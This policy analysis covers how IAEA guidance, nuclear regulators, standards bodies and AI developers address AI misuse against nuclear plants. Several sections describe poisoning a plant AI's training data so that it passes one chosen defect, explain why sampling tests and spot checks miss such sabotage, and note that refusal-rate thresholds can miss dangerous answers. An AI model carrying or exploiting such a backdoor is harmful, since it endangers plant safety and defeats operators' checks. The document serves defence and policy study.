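Lackner argues for few changes, because the new revision has to remain usable for at least ten years and nobody can predict which technologies will matter most by then. On emerging threats, she recommends "minimal, broad language", with details left to publications that the IAEA replaces more often. For example, she would have states regularly update their protection regimes to reflect changes in the threat, "including those due to new and emerging technologies". She would also have operators consider using such technologies for defence where appropriate.

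NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) calls for a fuller text. NTI worries that vague guidance will read as a list of aspirations, and that regulators, operators and visiting reviewers will each interpret it differently. It wants the text to define "what effective physical protection should achieve" but let each state choose its methods. Its proposals include formal programmes against insider threats, realistic mock attacks to test a site's defences, certified training for guards and fewer sites with weapons-usable material. Several build on pledges governments made at the Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016.

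NTI and Lackner disagree less than this suggests. NTI credits Lackner's paper with helping to launch its own, and repeats much of her proposed text on computer security almost word for word. Both want computer security covered throughout the document, because a separate chapter could make it look optional. Both warn that AI can quickly process public information and write code for an attacker, and NTI also warns about disinformation and drone swarms. Neither proposes any wording for INFCIRC/225 that mentions AI. They disagree over how much the text should require of states, with NTI wanting considerably more.

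Lackner has the better case about what the guidance should say on AI, since a sentence in INFCIRC/225 about what chatbots can do would be out of date by 2029. NTI has the better case about process, because "regularly" is too weak a standard for reviewing threats. A regulator that reviewed its threat assessment every five years could claim to comply, and AI models might have changed greatly in that time. NTI would instead recommend "continuous analysis of threats", with prompt warnings to operators and checks on how they respond. That would give a regulator grounds to act as soon as it had good evidence about a new model, without waiting for the next scheduled review.

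NTI says that the design basis threat should include tactics and capabilities that adversaries have demonstrated in the country or nearby regions. This would work badly for AI. Geography makes sense for armed groups, but anyone can download an open-weight model, so it becomes available in every region on the same day, and a state that waited for an attack nearby would act too late. NTI also proposes a minimum threat for nuclear power plants and Category I material that includes plausible capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated. This would suit AI much better, though NTI would put it in the Implementing Guides, where it would carry less authority.

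The profile is largely in line with Lackner's position. It calls for a limited revision that keeps the document's structure and level of detail and remains "technology-neutral". Before changing a paragraph, drafters are supposed to check whether its wording is already broad enough for a lower-tier publication to supply the rest. The profile leaves some room for NTI's ideas because other topics from the earlier review are still open for discussion. But NTI would have to persuade states to reopen a compromise that took them years to reach.

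### Secrets pieced together from public facts

One of the lower-tier drafts, with the working number NST070, comes closer to the way AI might help an attacker. It will replace a 2015 Implementing Guide on protecting nuclear information. The September 2025 version, the IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), separates information from the things that carry it. A paper copy of a site security plan is an "information object", which somebody can label and lock in a safe. The facts in the plan are information, and a person who learns them another way does not need the paper.

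Most security rules protect objects. The draft guidance NST070 acknowledges that conventional measures generally work only on objects, equipment and people. It also warns that someone who obtains enough information may be able to infer the missing context. For example, a contractor might publish photographs of a new gate, while a job advertisement gives the length of a guard's shift and a planning application shows where a road will close. None of these details is secret, but an attacker might combine them to work out when the site is easiest to approach.

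The draft addresses this by looking at collections as well as single documents. Items that are harmless individually can become sensitive as a group if the relationship between them gives an adversary useful context, and the group may then need a higher classification than any of its parts. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a conference paper by StJohn-Green and a co-author, connects this to large language models, a concern also raised at the VCDNP workshops. The paper praises the draft and argues that the 2015 guide had no structured way to deal with this kind of inference.

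The approach is limited because a regulator can classify only a collection that it holds. In the example above, the contractor, the employer and the planning office each hold one piece, and nobody has the whole collection until an attacker assembles it. A regulator also cannot recall documents that thousands of people have already downloaded. NST070 is therefore most useful before publication, when an official can ask what a new document would add to what is already public. Even then, the official may have to weigh secrecy against the public's interest in knowing about safety, and NST070 tells states to take transparency into account.

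NST070 also tells states to consider attacks that use false information to mislead decisions by people or machines, which would cover the altered pump readings described earlier. Where corrupted or missing data could do more harm than a leak, protecting the data's accuracy and availability should come before keeping them secret. The draft also covers suppliers. If a foreign contractor holds sensitive information, the state can impose controls through the contract or require the company to have a local presence. These controls could apply to a company that sells AI to a plant, but would not apply to a general-purpose model developer that has no contract with the plant and has seen only public documents.

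NST070 offers some support for Lackner's preference for broad language. Its passage on inference does not depend on any particular technology and fits language models well. But the drafters had nearly three years after ChatGPT's release to adjust their text, so the fit is weak evidence that they could have written it without knowing about such models.

### Do the lower tiers move fast enough?

To help the guidance keep pace with AI, Lackner and NTI both propose keeping the top-tier text stable and putting details that will age in the Implementing Guides and Technical Guidance. Whether this works depends on how quickly the IAEA can write and revise those lower-tier documents, and how fast AI is changing.

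METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks AI progress by estimating a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

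All of that growth took place during Step 5 of the INFCIRC/225 revision. At the same rate, the time horizon would double again during a single 120-day comment period, and about eight times between now and spring 2029, going from 27 hours to more than three years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, since the trend may well bend. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and doing well on them does not show that a model knows how to get past a guard. The 27-hour figure also comes from a newer and harder set of tasks than the early figure. Still, any estimate of what AI can do for an attacker will probably be out of date by the time it has gone through the Committee.

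Lower-tier guidance is not much quicker to produce. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022) for NST070 is dated March 2022, and the draft reached Step 12 three and a half years later, in September 2025. By then, regulators had used the same guide for a decade. Even an addendum would take a little over 25 months, as long as seven doublings of METR's time horizon. Implementing Guides are slow because they go through almost the same steps as INFCIRC/225, with the same Committee and the same 120 days for comments. States are more willing to reopen a technical manual than a text that their laws refer to, so the IAEA can revise the manual more often, but each revision still takes years.

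The IAEA has begun to add AI to the lower tiers of its guidance. In spring 2025, its *Nuclear security guidance under development* listed 17 texts, none with AI in the title. That June, the Guidance Committee approved a revision of the Technical Guidance on computer security for plant control systems, partly to cover AI and cloud computing. If the Committee was approving the profile, the shortest times in the manual imply publication between spring 2027 and spring 2028. The IAEA can also publish technical documents outside the Series, and is preparing one on AI in nuclear installations. This document may be useful to engineers, but it will not have the standing of text that member states have reviewed.

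Much of INFCIRC/225 does not need to change quickly. If AI mainly speeds up familiar kinds of attack, then layered defences, vetted staff and realistic tests remain good advice, however capable the models become. A vault that delays intruders for twelve minutes still does so if they used a chatbot to plan the raid. But judgements about who could find a weak route through the defences, and how easily, do go out of date. They belong in a state's design basis threat and its warnings to operators, both of which a government can change without IAEA approval, in weeks if necessary.

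Regulators need evidence about AI, however, and the division of IAEA guidance into tiers does little to help them get it. A regulator in a country with large AI companies can call them, or ask a government laboratory to test a model. A country building its first reactor may have a handful of nuclear security staff and nobody who has evaluated an AI model. Lackner notes that the more advanced nuclear states are particularly likely to follow the spirit of INFCIRC/225 without following every word, and that their rules may rest partly or mainly on how well protection performs. Newcomers probably rely more on the text itself, so a broad instruction to watch emerging technologies is least useful to the states that most depend on IAEA advice.

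NTI has suggested that states exchange non-sensitive information about threats, which would help if somebody had useful findings to share. The IAEA can write a lasting duty to keep threat assessments current into its guidance, but findings about AI models would have to come from elsewhere every few months, in a form that a small regulator without its own AI laboratory could use. A joint standard could arrange for those findings to be supplied, but it would have to operate outside the fourteen steps.

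## What rules apply to AI systems used inside nuclear plants?

AI software installed in a nuclear plant falls under the operator's existing licence. The operator must satisfy the national regulator that the plant is safe and secure, whatever technology it contains. If the software that monitors a pump is corrupted, the operator is responsible, even if a foreign vendor built it. This makes AI in plants easier to regulate than a public chatbot, whose developer holds no nuclear licence. The difficulty is mostly technical, because engineers have no agreed method for showing that an AI system is good enough for an important job. Most work on developing such a method deals with accidents and errors rather than sabotage.

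### Consequence and autonomy

The nearest thing to a common position comes from three national regulators: the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC in the United States. They set up a working group in November 2022, according to a briefing published by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024), and released *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) almost two years later. According to its disclaimer, the document is neither a requirement nor guidance from any of the three. If one of them accepts an AI system, the others may still want to do their own assessment.

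The regulators sort AI uses by how much harm a failure could cause and how independently the system acts. The first two examples in the table are illustrations, and the last two come from the regulators.

| Region | Harm if the AI fails | Role of people | Example | What the regulators look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | They decide, with AI advice | Searching old maintenance records | More freedom to deploy |
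| 2 | Little or none | They supervise, or do not intervene | Adjusting the heating in an office block | Upkeep of the model and control over changes |
| 3 | Could be significant | They can check the output before using it | Helping to design a safety system | A robust check of every output |
| 4 | Could be significant | They may have no time to check | Optimising reactor control or protection | Proof that the AI works, or a sturdier system to contain its failures |

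It can be hard to tell which region a system belongs in. The regulators describe software that analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbines and recommends less maintenance. Although the turbines are outside the reactor, poorer maintenance could make them shut down more often, and each shutdown could force the reactor to shut down too, which puts extra demands on its safety systems.

The three regulators ask developers and operators to consider first whether they need AI, since engineers can analyse a simpler device more fully. No standard exactly covers an AI adviser in a control room, for example. An operator who wanted one would gather the standards on control rooms, software and equipment classification, identify where the AI does not fit them, and add protection to fill the gaps.

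Much of that protection comes from the equipment around the AI. A conventional device can reject any command outside a safe range, which makes safety depend more on the device and less on the AI. The regulators favour this approach because they know of no method for calculating how often an AI component will fail. They also think testing alone cannot give significant assurance, since most AI systems have far too many internal states to test.

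Human checks on AI can also fail. Reactor operators can memorise a conventional logic circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but they cannot do this with a neural network. After months of correct answers from the AI, they may stop checking it, leaving the plant without a working human backup. The regulators want designers to decide in advance how a person will know when to step in, how that person will take control, and when control can return to the AI.

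### What the regulators have issued since

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides in October 2024. It found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clearer guidance. One such area is software for safety-related uses, where the guides were adequate but might need additions, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC has since formed a working group on regulatory gaps. It has also worked with two national laboratories on a tabletop study of machine learning that monitors equipment, and they presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

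Other NRC projects concern the agency's own work. One, with French and German partners, will describe how regulators can use language software to sort reports of events at plants. (The NRC's website now calls all of this "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order substituted for AI, as the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.)

ONR has also examined particular cases in a "sandbox", a trial in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone asks for approval. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the seven-month project, which covered two types of use with four nuclear companies. In the first, software would inspect X-ray images of welds, and a radiographer would review every weld it flagged but only a sample of those it cleared. The second included software that visually identifies items of nuclear waste. It is right only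 about 80% of the time, but a separate, AI-free radiation detector checks each item the software identifies.

ONR found no fundamental reason why these ideas would be incompatible with British regulation, which sets goals and lets operators choose how to meet them. It thinks this approach accommodates AI better than detailed rules do, but the NRC, which relies more on detailed rules, reached much the same conclusion about the compatibility of its own system. Both findings mean that an operator can apply to use AI under existing law, but not that the regulator would know how to judge a difficult application. Research that ONR commissioned and summarises in the same report found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences, although AI combined with conventional technology could work in a wide range of uses.

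A government innovation fund paid for the project, whose stated aims included accelerating the use of AI. ONR (2026) states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team will decide on any real application. This separation matters because staff who have spent months helping to improve a proposal may find it harder to reject.

### The slow work of technical standards

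An inspector can hold an operator to a technical standard more easily than to a list of principles. The IEC's subcommittee SC 45A writes most of the international standards for nuclear instrumentation and control. The IEC also shares a committee with ISO that covers AI in general.

A standard starts as a proposal from a national committee or another authorised body. If enough members support it and offer experts, a working group writes a draft. Many of these experts come from vendors, operators and laboratories. National members comment on successive drafts, then each country casts one vote. Excluding abstentions, a text normally passes if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A single objecting country therefore cannot block a standard, although it might be able to block INFCIRC/225. Some outside organisations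 can send experts as liaisons, but they cannot vote.

Developing a standard usually takes about three years. If somebody had proposed a nuclear AI standard on the day the three regulators released their paper, it would be due around September 2027. The regulators thought AI-specific consensus standards for the nuclear field were unlikely to be available in the near future. Eighteen months later, in its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, the consultancy Adelard judged AI standards still too immature to provide a solid basis for assessing systems in use.

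Operators can still draw on several published texts.

| Text | What it covers | What it leaves out on AI security |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62645 (2019) | Requirements for protecting a plant's digital control and electrical systems from cyber-attack, graded by consequence | Specific tests for tampering with training data or a trained model |
| IEC 63096 (2020) | Security controls for the same systems, such as limits on access | Controls designed for machine learning |
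| IEC TR 63486 | Ways to manage cyber risk in those systems | Binding requirements, since it is a technical report |
| IEC TR 63468 (2023) | Uses of AI in nuclear facilities | Binding requirements, for the same reason |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How any organisation should manage AI: policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and audits | Nuclear threats, and any pass mark for a particular system |

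The last two IEC numbers differ only in the order of two digits, which is easy to miss in a contract. IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2023) is the one about AI. It may help a future committee agree on terms, but operators cannot comply with it as they can with IEC 62645.

ISO/IEC 42001 is likely to cause more confusion, because an independent auditor can certify a company against it. A certified vendor has shown that it has a system for managing AI risks, but the auditor has not tested what would happen at a plant if somebody corrupted the vendor's pump monitor. IEC 62645 does cover deliberate attacks on plant equipment, and its controls on access and changes would also help to protect an AI system. But attackers can also change what an AI system does through its training data, possibly years before the plant buys it.

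### RegLab: regulators and companies work through an imaginary plant

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, has tried a quicker way of working together. Its International Regulatory Laboratory, or RegLab, brings regulators, operators, vendors and technologists together to examine a technology before plants adopt it. The first cycle examined AI that monitors live data from many sensors and flags anything unusual. The NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* records that about 30 people from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States met in Toronto in October 2025.

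Participants in the OECD NEA project start with a short problem statement and develop it into a detailed hypothetical use of AI. They then write a mock case arguing that the system would be acceptable, covering safety, security, IAEA safeguards and environmental protection, and look for weaknesses in it over two workshops (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*, 2026). Because the case is hypothetical, a regulator can object to an argument without rejecting an application, and an operator can discuss a weakness without admitting that its own plant has it.

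This makes RegLab a promising method for a field where much information is secret, but also somewhat less realistic. ONR attributes much of what it learned from its sandbox to the detail that companies supplied about their own proposals. An imaginary plant includes complications such as awkward old wiring only if someone thinks to add them.

The first RegLab report, released in 2026, covers two main problems, explainability and data. Explainability is the ability to show how an AI system reached its answer. Participants thought it useful but insufficient where a failure could seriously affect safety. They were most cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, and suggested checking the AI against fixed rules or a physics model. Operators have plenty of data, but a regulator needs to know where it came from and whether it represents the conditions the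 AI will operate in.

The NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* recommends that working groups next write good-practice guidance, with priority for standards on testing AI, clear limits on its use, ways to manage the remaining risk, training, and common labels for data. The list has no separate item for deliberate attacks, even though the mock case included security. Such attacks may get more attention later, as NEA slides from 2025 list "AI and cyber security" among the topics planned for 2026–2027. About 40 people from eight countries attended a second workshop in South Korea in May 2026, according to the NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop*.

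RegLab represents regulators and the nuclear industry well, but the NEA's descriptions of the participants do not mention campaign groups or other civil society organisations. Its results are advisory, and regulators are free to ignore them.

### Why safety tests cannot rule out sabotage

The weld software shows why a system can pass a sound safety test and still be open to attack. The target is 95% confidence that the software finds at least 90% of serious defects. One simple way to demonstrate this is to test it on 29 welds with known defects. Finding all 29 meets the target, because software with a true detection rate of only 90% would have a 0.9²⁹ chance of doing so, or about 4.7%.

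The calculation assumes that the test welds resemble those the software will inspect in the plant. This is reasonable for accidental defects if the engineers choose their samples well. But if somebody has altered the training images so that the software passes one unusual kind of flaw and behaves correctly on everything else, it would still find all 29 defects, or all 290 in a longer test, unless the test included that kind. Its detection rate for that flaw could be close to zero. In *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data* (2020), Eggers and Sample, of Idaho National Laboratory, identify the underlying weakness as builders' assumption that the training data include everything the model will need to interpret.

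Spot checks have a similar limit. Suppose the radiographer checks one in twenty of the welds that the software clears. If the software has wrongly cleared 100 welds, the chance that the radiographer checks none of them is under 1%. If it has wrongly cleared only one, the chance that the radiographer doesn't check it is 95%. Spot checks are therefore more likely to catch random faults, which tend to recur, than sabotage, which may require only one bad weld to be cleared.

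Backup systems also lose some of their value against a deliberate attack. Two independent checks that each miss one fault in ten will together miss one in a hundred, but they can miss more if an attacker corrupts data or a supplier they share. A physics model is a better second check than another trained model because attackers cannot corrupt it through training data, but it offers little protection if both checks get their readings from the same altered sensor.

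Adelard rates the risk of an AI system partly by whether anyone would notice a failure. Where a failure could seriously affect a safety function, Adelard rates the risk as medium if conventional monitors or staff would easily detect the fault, and high if the output would be wrong but plausible. This distinction is also useful for security, because a capable attacker would try to cause a plausible error. Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of its ratings because it is hard to estimate for AI. Past failure rates would be of little use in predicting sabotage anyway, since the attacker chooses when the failure happens.

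The three regulators recognise that people can alter an AI system's behaviour in new ways, including through its training data, and that showing it is secure may need new methods, but they do not set out those methods. ONR's sandbox report is more practical about suppliers. It says operators should trace the origin of all outside data, models and software, examine suppliers strictly, and keep doing so for as long as they use the product. Yet the one-day workshops at the centre of the project covered requirements, performance, later monitoring and teamwork between people and AI, so attackers would have come up only as part of one of those subjects.

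An operator can assess the risk without estimating an attacker's skill by assuming that the attacker controls the AI and asking what its worst possible output could do. The worst outcome may be acceptable if a separate device blocks every dangerous command. But such a device protects much better against bad commands than against false reassurance. If a corrupted pump monitor reports a failing pump as healthy, the report looks normal and breaks no limits. The plant then needs another way to detect the failure, or inspections that continue whatever the AI reports.

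### Guidance and research at the IAEA

The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) gives general advice on using AI throughout a plant's life. ONR notes that it covers data, explainability and how people interact with AI. It is part of the IAEA's Nuclear Energy Series, so it does not have the standing of INFCIRC/225, but this matters little to an engineer planning a first project.

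The Agency has also started a research project on the computer security of AI in nuclear technologies. Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* reports that the project will develop ways to find vulnerabilities, protect systems and train staff, as well as security assessment tools that use AI. Research organisations in any member state could apply until 30 November 2025. The project comes closest to providing the missing security tests, but IAEA research projects of this kind normally run for several years, and committees will need the results before they can write a standard.

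### Learning from incidents

Accidents such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima have strongly shaped nuclear safety rules. In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, Verma and Williams (2025) want the industry to anticipate AI problems before they contribute to another accident. They propose a global observatory to help with this, modelled on one proposed for genome editing. It would draw on the history of similar technologies, weak early signs of trouble, and the concerns of both experts and the public.

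Nobody has a full picture of where the nuclear industry uses AI. Verma and Williams describe adoption as rapid and largely ungoverned, while the IAEA says it is at an early stage, with pilot projects and limited deployment. They are probably describing different uses. AI is still rare in equipment that affects safety, but engineers and researchers already use chatbots to analyse data and draft reports, often without recording it. An error in one of those reports could reach a plant even if no AI system is installed there. Verma and Williams would therefore require people to declare their use of AI in all nuclear work.

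An observatory would be most useful for security if it also collected incident reports. Several plants may buy the same trained model, and the three regulators warn that a shared fault could affect many reactors at once. One plant might have little reason to investigate a strange reading, but the same reading at three plants with one supplier could be the first sign of tampering. Operators would have to report unexplained errors as well as confirmed attacks, because a well-planned attack would probably look like an ordinary fault to the first plant that noticed it.

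## What have AI developers promised or been required to do about nuclear misuse?

Nuclear regulators do not oversee the companies that run public chatbots, so safeguards against people using a chatbot to target a nuclear plant depend on the companies' own promises and general AI law. The law now goes further than most of the promises. The EU's code of practice for AI and state laws in California and New York all explicitly mention nuclear weapons or attacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta do not include these among the risks they track under their main safety policies, and press summaries of a September 2026 agreement between six companies and the White House do not mention them.

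### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable, and explain what the company would do as a model approached them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

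The Seoul text names no particular weapon. The ministers who met in Seoul the next day gave chemical and biological weapons, but not nuclear ones, as examples of severe risk. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes the companies as publicly committed to reducing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. Some companies made that promise in their own policies, but the Seoul text let each signatory choose which risks to address.

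The commitments were reasonably effective at getting companies to publish safety frameworks. By mid-2025 about a dozen companies had one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists recurring features, such as conditions for halting deployment and a stated intention to test models without underestimating their abilities. But nobody was responsible for checking whether the frameworks' thresholds were sensible or whether two companies meant the same thing by them.

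### What the companies' own policies track

The table compares five American developers and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so each row describes only the version listed.

| Developer and version | Is nuclear or radiological misuse tracked? | Threshold | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
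| Anthropic, July 2026 | No, only chemical and biological weapons | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use such weapons | No fixed test; the company argues its case in regular risk reports | Classifiers, access controls, paid attempts to break the safeguards, protection against theft of the model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No, listed only as a subject for research | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats | Capability tests in biology and chemistry | Stronger safeguards before release |
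| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, alongside chemical and biological weapons | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Questions graded by experts, some on nuclear and radiological subjects | Review of a safety case before release, tighter security for the model |
| Meta, February 2025 | No, only chemical and biological weapons | A model that would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios | Expert probing and uplift studies | Stop development; hold back release if the uplift is significant but falls short of this |
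| xAI, August 2025 | Yes, among weapons of mass destruction | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" | Refusal tests, plus public benchmarks mostly on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Filters and training to refuse |
| DeepSeek, end of 2025 | No framework of this kind published | None published | None published against a threshold | None published |

Anthropic's policy used to cover radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2024 version reserved stricter safeguards for models that could help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help the CBRN programme of a moderately resourced state, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Both weapons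 thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) are limited to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic seems to have narrowed the policy when it completely rewrote it in February 2026, and the change log gives no reason for the narrowing.

Anthropic's models still have some nuclear safeguards. The company built a classifier for nuclear conversations with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and in December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for California that covers radiological and nuclear threats. But the risk reports required by its main policy every three to six months need not assess nuclear misuse, though they must assess chemical and biological weapons. The policy mentions energy and weapons development as fields where AI could dangerously speed up research, but for now Anthropic tests for that only in AI research.

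OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to its research topics in April 2025, for the reasons given earlier. Google DeepMind kept tracking them. In 2025, its specialists graded Gemini 2.5's answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, although the multiple-choice tests covered only biology and chemistry. Amazon's framework also has a CBRN threshold, which led to the study that found radiological uplift. The best argument for tracking nuclear and radiological risks is that a company that tracked only biology and chemistry would have had no reason to run the radiological part of that study.

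DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but China's national guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, warns about the spread of knowledge on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework, which a government-backed standards committee issued in September 2025, is voluntary and sets no thresholds. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, testing models for dangerous capabilities before release is the strongest point of agreement between China and the United States. A Chinese developer might therefore accept a shared test for nuclear risks more readily than DeepSeek's absence from the Seoul commitments suggests.

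### Why biology gets more attention

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container into a government building beside the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and he told officials that a chatbot had given him the recipe. Hersman and Nelson use the story to show how AI-assisted pandemics came to dominate the discussion. A nuclear specialist could hardly have staged a similar demonstration, because they would have lacked the nuclear material.

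That is a good reason for the difference in attention. A pathogen also copies itself, so one person who succeeded once could kill millions. If a company could test for only one kind of weapon, biological weapons would be a defensible choice.

Other reasons have less to do with the size of the risk. Biologists outside government can write and publish tests for AI models, but much of the information needed for a test on nuclear weapons is secret. The widely used Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and none on nuclear weapons. A company that relies on public benchmarks will therefore measure biological risk well but hardly measure nuclear risk. Hersman and Nelson suspect that the lack of classified data also helps explain why major developers have retreated from earlier safety commitments.

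Caution about publishing makes the imbalance worse. The Frontier Model Forum's web page *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on AI and nuclear or radiological threats can spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, so the Forum releases material only after expert review. This is sensible for any single paper, but it leaves smaller developers with little to copy, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing found no risk or never looked.

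Hersman and Nelson object most to the assumption that safeguards against someone making a virus alone will also catch other attackers. They want separate tests for each kind of weapon, because the technical steps differ, and more attention to states and organised groups. Their examples are mostly chemical and explosive, but the argument is even stronger for nuclear security. A filter that recognises dangerous virology would not be expected to flag a request to compare a power station's planning applications with its job advertisements.

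### What happens when thresholds differ

Suppose five developers each had a model equally able to help with a radiological plan. Under the policies in the table, a government that asked all five whether their models had crossed a nuclear threshold would get answers it could not compare. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the help added enough expected harm to count as severe. xAI would measure how often its model refused to answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would have no threshold to apply in their main policies.

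The xAI measure is particularly hard to compare with the others because it tests how often a model refuses, not what it is able to do. A model that refuses 96% of forbidden questions passes, no matter how it answers the other 4%. The measure might also miss the attack planning that most worried participants in the VCDNP workshops, since that planning could be done through many ordinary questions about public documents.

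Even companies that use the word "uplift" measure it from different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Amazon's study compared people who had its model with people who had the internet. In a hypothetical case, novices have a 10% chance of producing a workable plan without AI, and three successive models raise it to 14%, 18% and 22%. If the threshold is a gain of 10 percentage points, no model reaches it when the company compares each one with its predecessor, but the third model exceeds it when compared with the original 10%.

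Parties to a shared standard would have to agree on the starting point and the scenario before debating the number. They would also have to deal with competition. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would bring its own risks down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Critics can fairly call this a weaker promise, but Anthropic's reasoning also supports joint rules. The company concludes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge developers' safety arguments.

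In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the head of the Frontier Model Forum told a committee of the US Congress that all six Forum members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had joined a private agreement to share information on threats, including CBRN threats. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law lets them share. The agreement does not include xAI or the Chinese developers, and it sets no thresholds.

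### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU has come closest to having many parties draft a common text. Its AI Act gives extra duties to providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Act describes these duties, such as assessing and reducing the risk, in a few lines, and a code of practice fills in the detail.

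Work began in September 2024, when nearly 1,000 people registered for the opening meeting. They came from AI companies, businesses that build on AI models, universities, campaign groups and copyright holders. The European Commission's AI Office ran the process, but thirteen independent experts, mostly academics, chaired the four working groups and wrote the drafts. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chaired the group on technical measures. Each group covered a regulatory task, such as assessing or reducing risks, so none dealt specifically with nuclear matters.

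The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, collecting written comments each time. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. The process still took less than ten months, whereas an addendum to IAEA guidance takes at least about 25. It was fast partly because the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025, so companies that disliked a draft could not count on avoiding rules altogether.

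The biggest arguments about scope concerned risks other than weapons. The first draft's list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, the compulsory list had only four risks (CBRN, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), and threats to fundamental rights had moved to a list of further risks to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final Code requires companies to search more generally for risks to rights, health and public security, but the four are still the only specific risks that every signatory must assess.

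Its CBRN entry is the broadest wording on nuclear misuse in any of the rules discussed here. It covers "attacks or accidents", and includes making it significantly easier to acquire, release or use "related weapons or materials". For each of the four risks, a company that signs the safety chapter has to:

- study how the harm could happen and test its model for the relevant abilities;
- define measurable tiers of risk, and decide in advance what it will accept;
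- apply safeguards, and protect the model itself from theft;
- send the AI Office a report on the model before releasing it in the EU;
- report serious incidents, within two days if they disrupt critical infrastructure.

Each company still chooses its own risk tiers, so two signatories could assess the same nuclear risk in good faith and set different limits. The AI Office would see both limits, however, and could ask why they differ.

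Companies must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no more dangerous than a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a great deal for nuclear risks, because few evaluators are both qualified and independent.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act applies whether or not a company signs. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then focuses on whether it follows the Code. A company that has not signed must demonstrate compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, including signatories, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets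 the amount.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers nuclear misuse. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the initial list of signatories.

### Did industry have too much influence?

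Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that large AI companies had privileged access. The chairs held special workshops for model providers, while most other participants attended large online meetings where they could submit short questions and vote for each other's. The groups linked this access to the weakening of the drafts.

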